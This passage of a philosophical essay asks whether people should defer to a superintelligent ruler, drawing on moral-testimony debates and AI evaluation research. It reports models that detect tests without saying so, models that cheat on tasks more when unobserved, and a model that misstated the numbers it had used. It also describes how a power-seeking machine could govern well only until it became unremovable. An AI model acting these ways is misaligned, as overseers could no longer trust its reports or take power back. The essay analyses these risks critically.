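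Alison Hills doubts that people should defer even to an expert they have correctly identified. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes a woman who enjoys eating meat, begins to wonder whether it is wrong, and simply accepts a reliable friend's word that it is. Hills allows that the woman may now know eating meat is wrong. But the woman doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it in her own words or judge a slightly different case, such as eating eggs. Hills thinks people should aim for that understanding, and that acting well involves acting for the right reasons.

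A superintelligence could meet much of this objection by explaining its reasons. People who followed the explanation could judge for themselves, and the superintelligence would seldom need to overrule them. It would need power over them mostly when they couldn't follow its reasons or didn't find them convincing, and in those cases they would be least able to tell whether it was right.

David Enoch takes the other side in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines having to decide whether to support a war. He has tended to support wars at first and regret it afterwards, while a friend has usually been right from the start. Enoch thinks he should defer to the friend, because relying on his own judgment would put other people at greater risk of a serious wrong for the sake of doing his own moral thinking.

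This is a strong argument, and it partly answers McGrath. Enoch can check his friend's opinions against the ones he reaches himself after seeing how the wars turned out. People might likewise find that they kept coming to agree with a superintelligence. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence if the superintelligence had chosen what they read in the meantime.

Enoch's argument also depends on the danger to other people, which is much smaller when the woman chooses her own job. And Enoch still casts his own vote on the war and can stop listening to his friend if he starts giving bad advice.

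### Whether tests can reveal a machine's values

A ruler could know exactly what was good for people and not want it for them. Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, was popular with his patients. A public inquiry found that he had murdered at least 215 of them. His medical knowledge helped him make the deaths look natural.

AI developers look for bad motives by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and seeing what it does. This works badly if the model can tell it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often, 72% of the time, and disclosed this more often, in 11% of interactions.

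Researchers can also look for signs of this awareness inside a model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results from automated audits, in which an investigator examines the model's internal states and a judge scores what they show. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

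In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Sometimes the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

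peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it tests only one task. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost perfectly honest. When the automatic grader marked some of its answers as cheating, peralice read what the model had written and concluded that the grader must be faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the numbers the model said it had used were not the ones in its code.

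If a machine behaves well whenever it suspects a test, passing tests is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. In the formula, $q$ moves towards 1. A superintelligence would presumably be much better than Fable 5.2 at recognising tests, though researchers may also get better at reading a machine's internal states.

A developer can offer evidence in place of proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how the company trained the current models, and on tests of their behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from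 "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

A company that publishes a worse rating for its own product is doing more than wishful thinking. But the argument combines several judgments of likelihood, each of which could be mistaken, and the company making them also sells the models.

### Questions that nobody can score

People might ask other AI systems to judge whether a machine was fit to rule. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a more modest version of this ability, telling good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

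Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may not have done much better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of carrying out tasks.

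Some research tasks have a numerical result that anyone can check. As frmsaul argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), people can give such a task even to an AI they don't trust, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

The low scores on TASTE don't strictly prove that the models have bad judgment, because answers are graded against researchers' opinions. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time. A superintelligence with better judgment than all of them would often disagree with them and lose points for it. Today's models are much more likely to be wrong than to have better judgment than the researchers. But people could not tell from the score alone whether a model's judgment was far better than their own or worse.

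People can at least test a research proposal later by carrying it out and seeing whether it works. But if a ruler tells a woman that a quiet life would be better for her than an ambitious one, she can try both and still not know whether the ruler was right.

### Nobody verifies human rulers either

A defender of the ruler can reply that voters have never verified a president's values. Politicians know when people are watching them, and behave accordingly. Researchers can examine a model's internal states or run a thousand copies of it through a crisis to see what it does, which nobody can do with a prime minister. Yet people let governments make them wear seat belts and save for retirement. On this view, a machine that people can't fully verify should be compared with the governments they have now, which they can't verify either.

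This reply defeats the third premise as it stands, because hardly any government would satisfy it. But being able to remove rulers gives people another reason to put up with them, even when they can't verify what the rulers know. A more plausible premise is that people should let a ruler overrule them only if they either have good reason to believe it knows what is good for them or can take the power back if it turns out not to know.

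A permanent machine ruler could still do less harm on average than a series of elected governments. Suppose one elected government in five is bad and each lasts five years. A country would have 20 bad years in an average century. If a permanent machine had a 2% chance of being bad, the average would be two bad years, although the country would actually get either none or a hundred. If a bad year did equal harm under either ruler, the machine would do less harm on average as long as its chance of being bad was below 20%. If a bad machine did a hundred times as much harm each year as a bad government, that chance would have to be below 0.2%.

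A country that holds elections doesn't need to know any of these numbers, because it can find out that a government is bad by living under it and then vote it out. But before choosing a permanent machine ruler, a country has to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 30%, and the available tests can't show which.

A ruler's mistakes become harder to notice and more harmful as the ruler's reach grows. A bad human ruler usually governs one country and needs soldiers and clerks, some of whom may refuse to obey. People can also compare their lives with those in other countries. East Germans could see how West Germans lived, and so many left that in 1961 their government built a wall to keep them in. Nobody could make that comparison if one superintelligence governed the whole world. Its copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, more so than human officials do.

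The defender might therefore suggest a trial in which a superintelligence governs several regions for ten years while others keep their existing governments. Each region could end the arrangement at any time. This would be far safer than a permanent transfer of power, and it would reveal a lot about the machine's competence. But it would show only how the machine behaved while people could still remove it, and a machine that wanted power for its own ends would have good reason to govern well until they no longer could.
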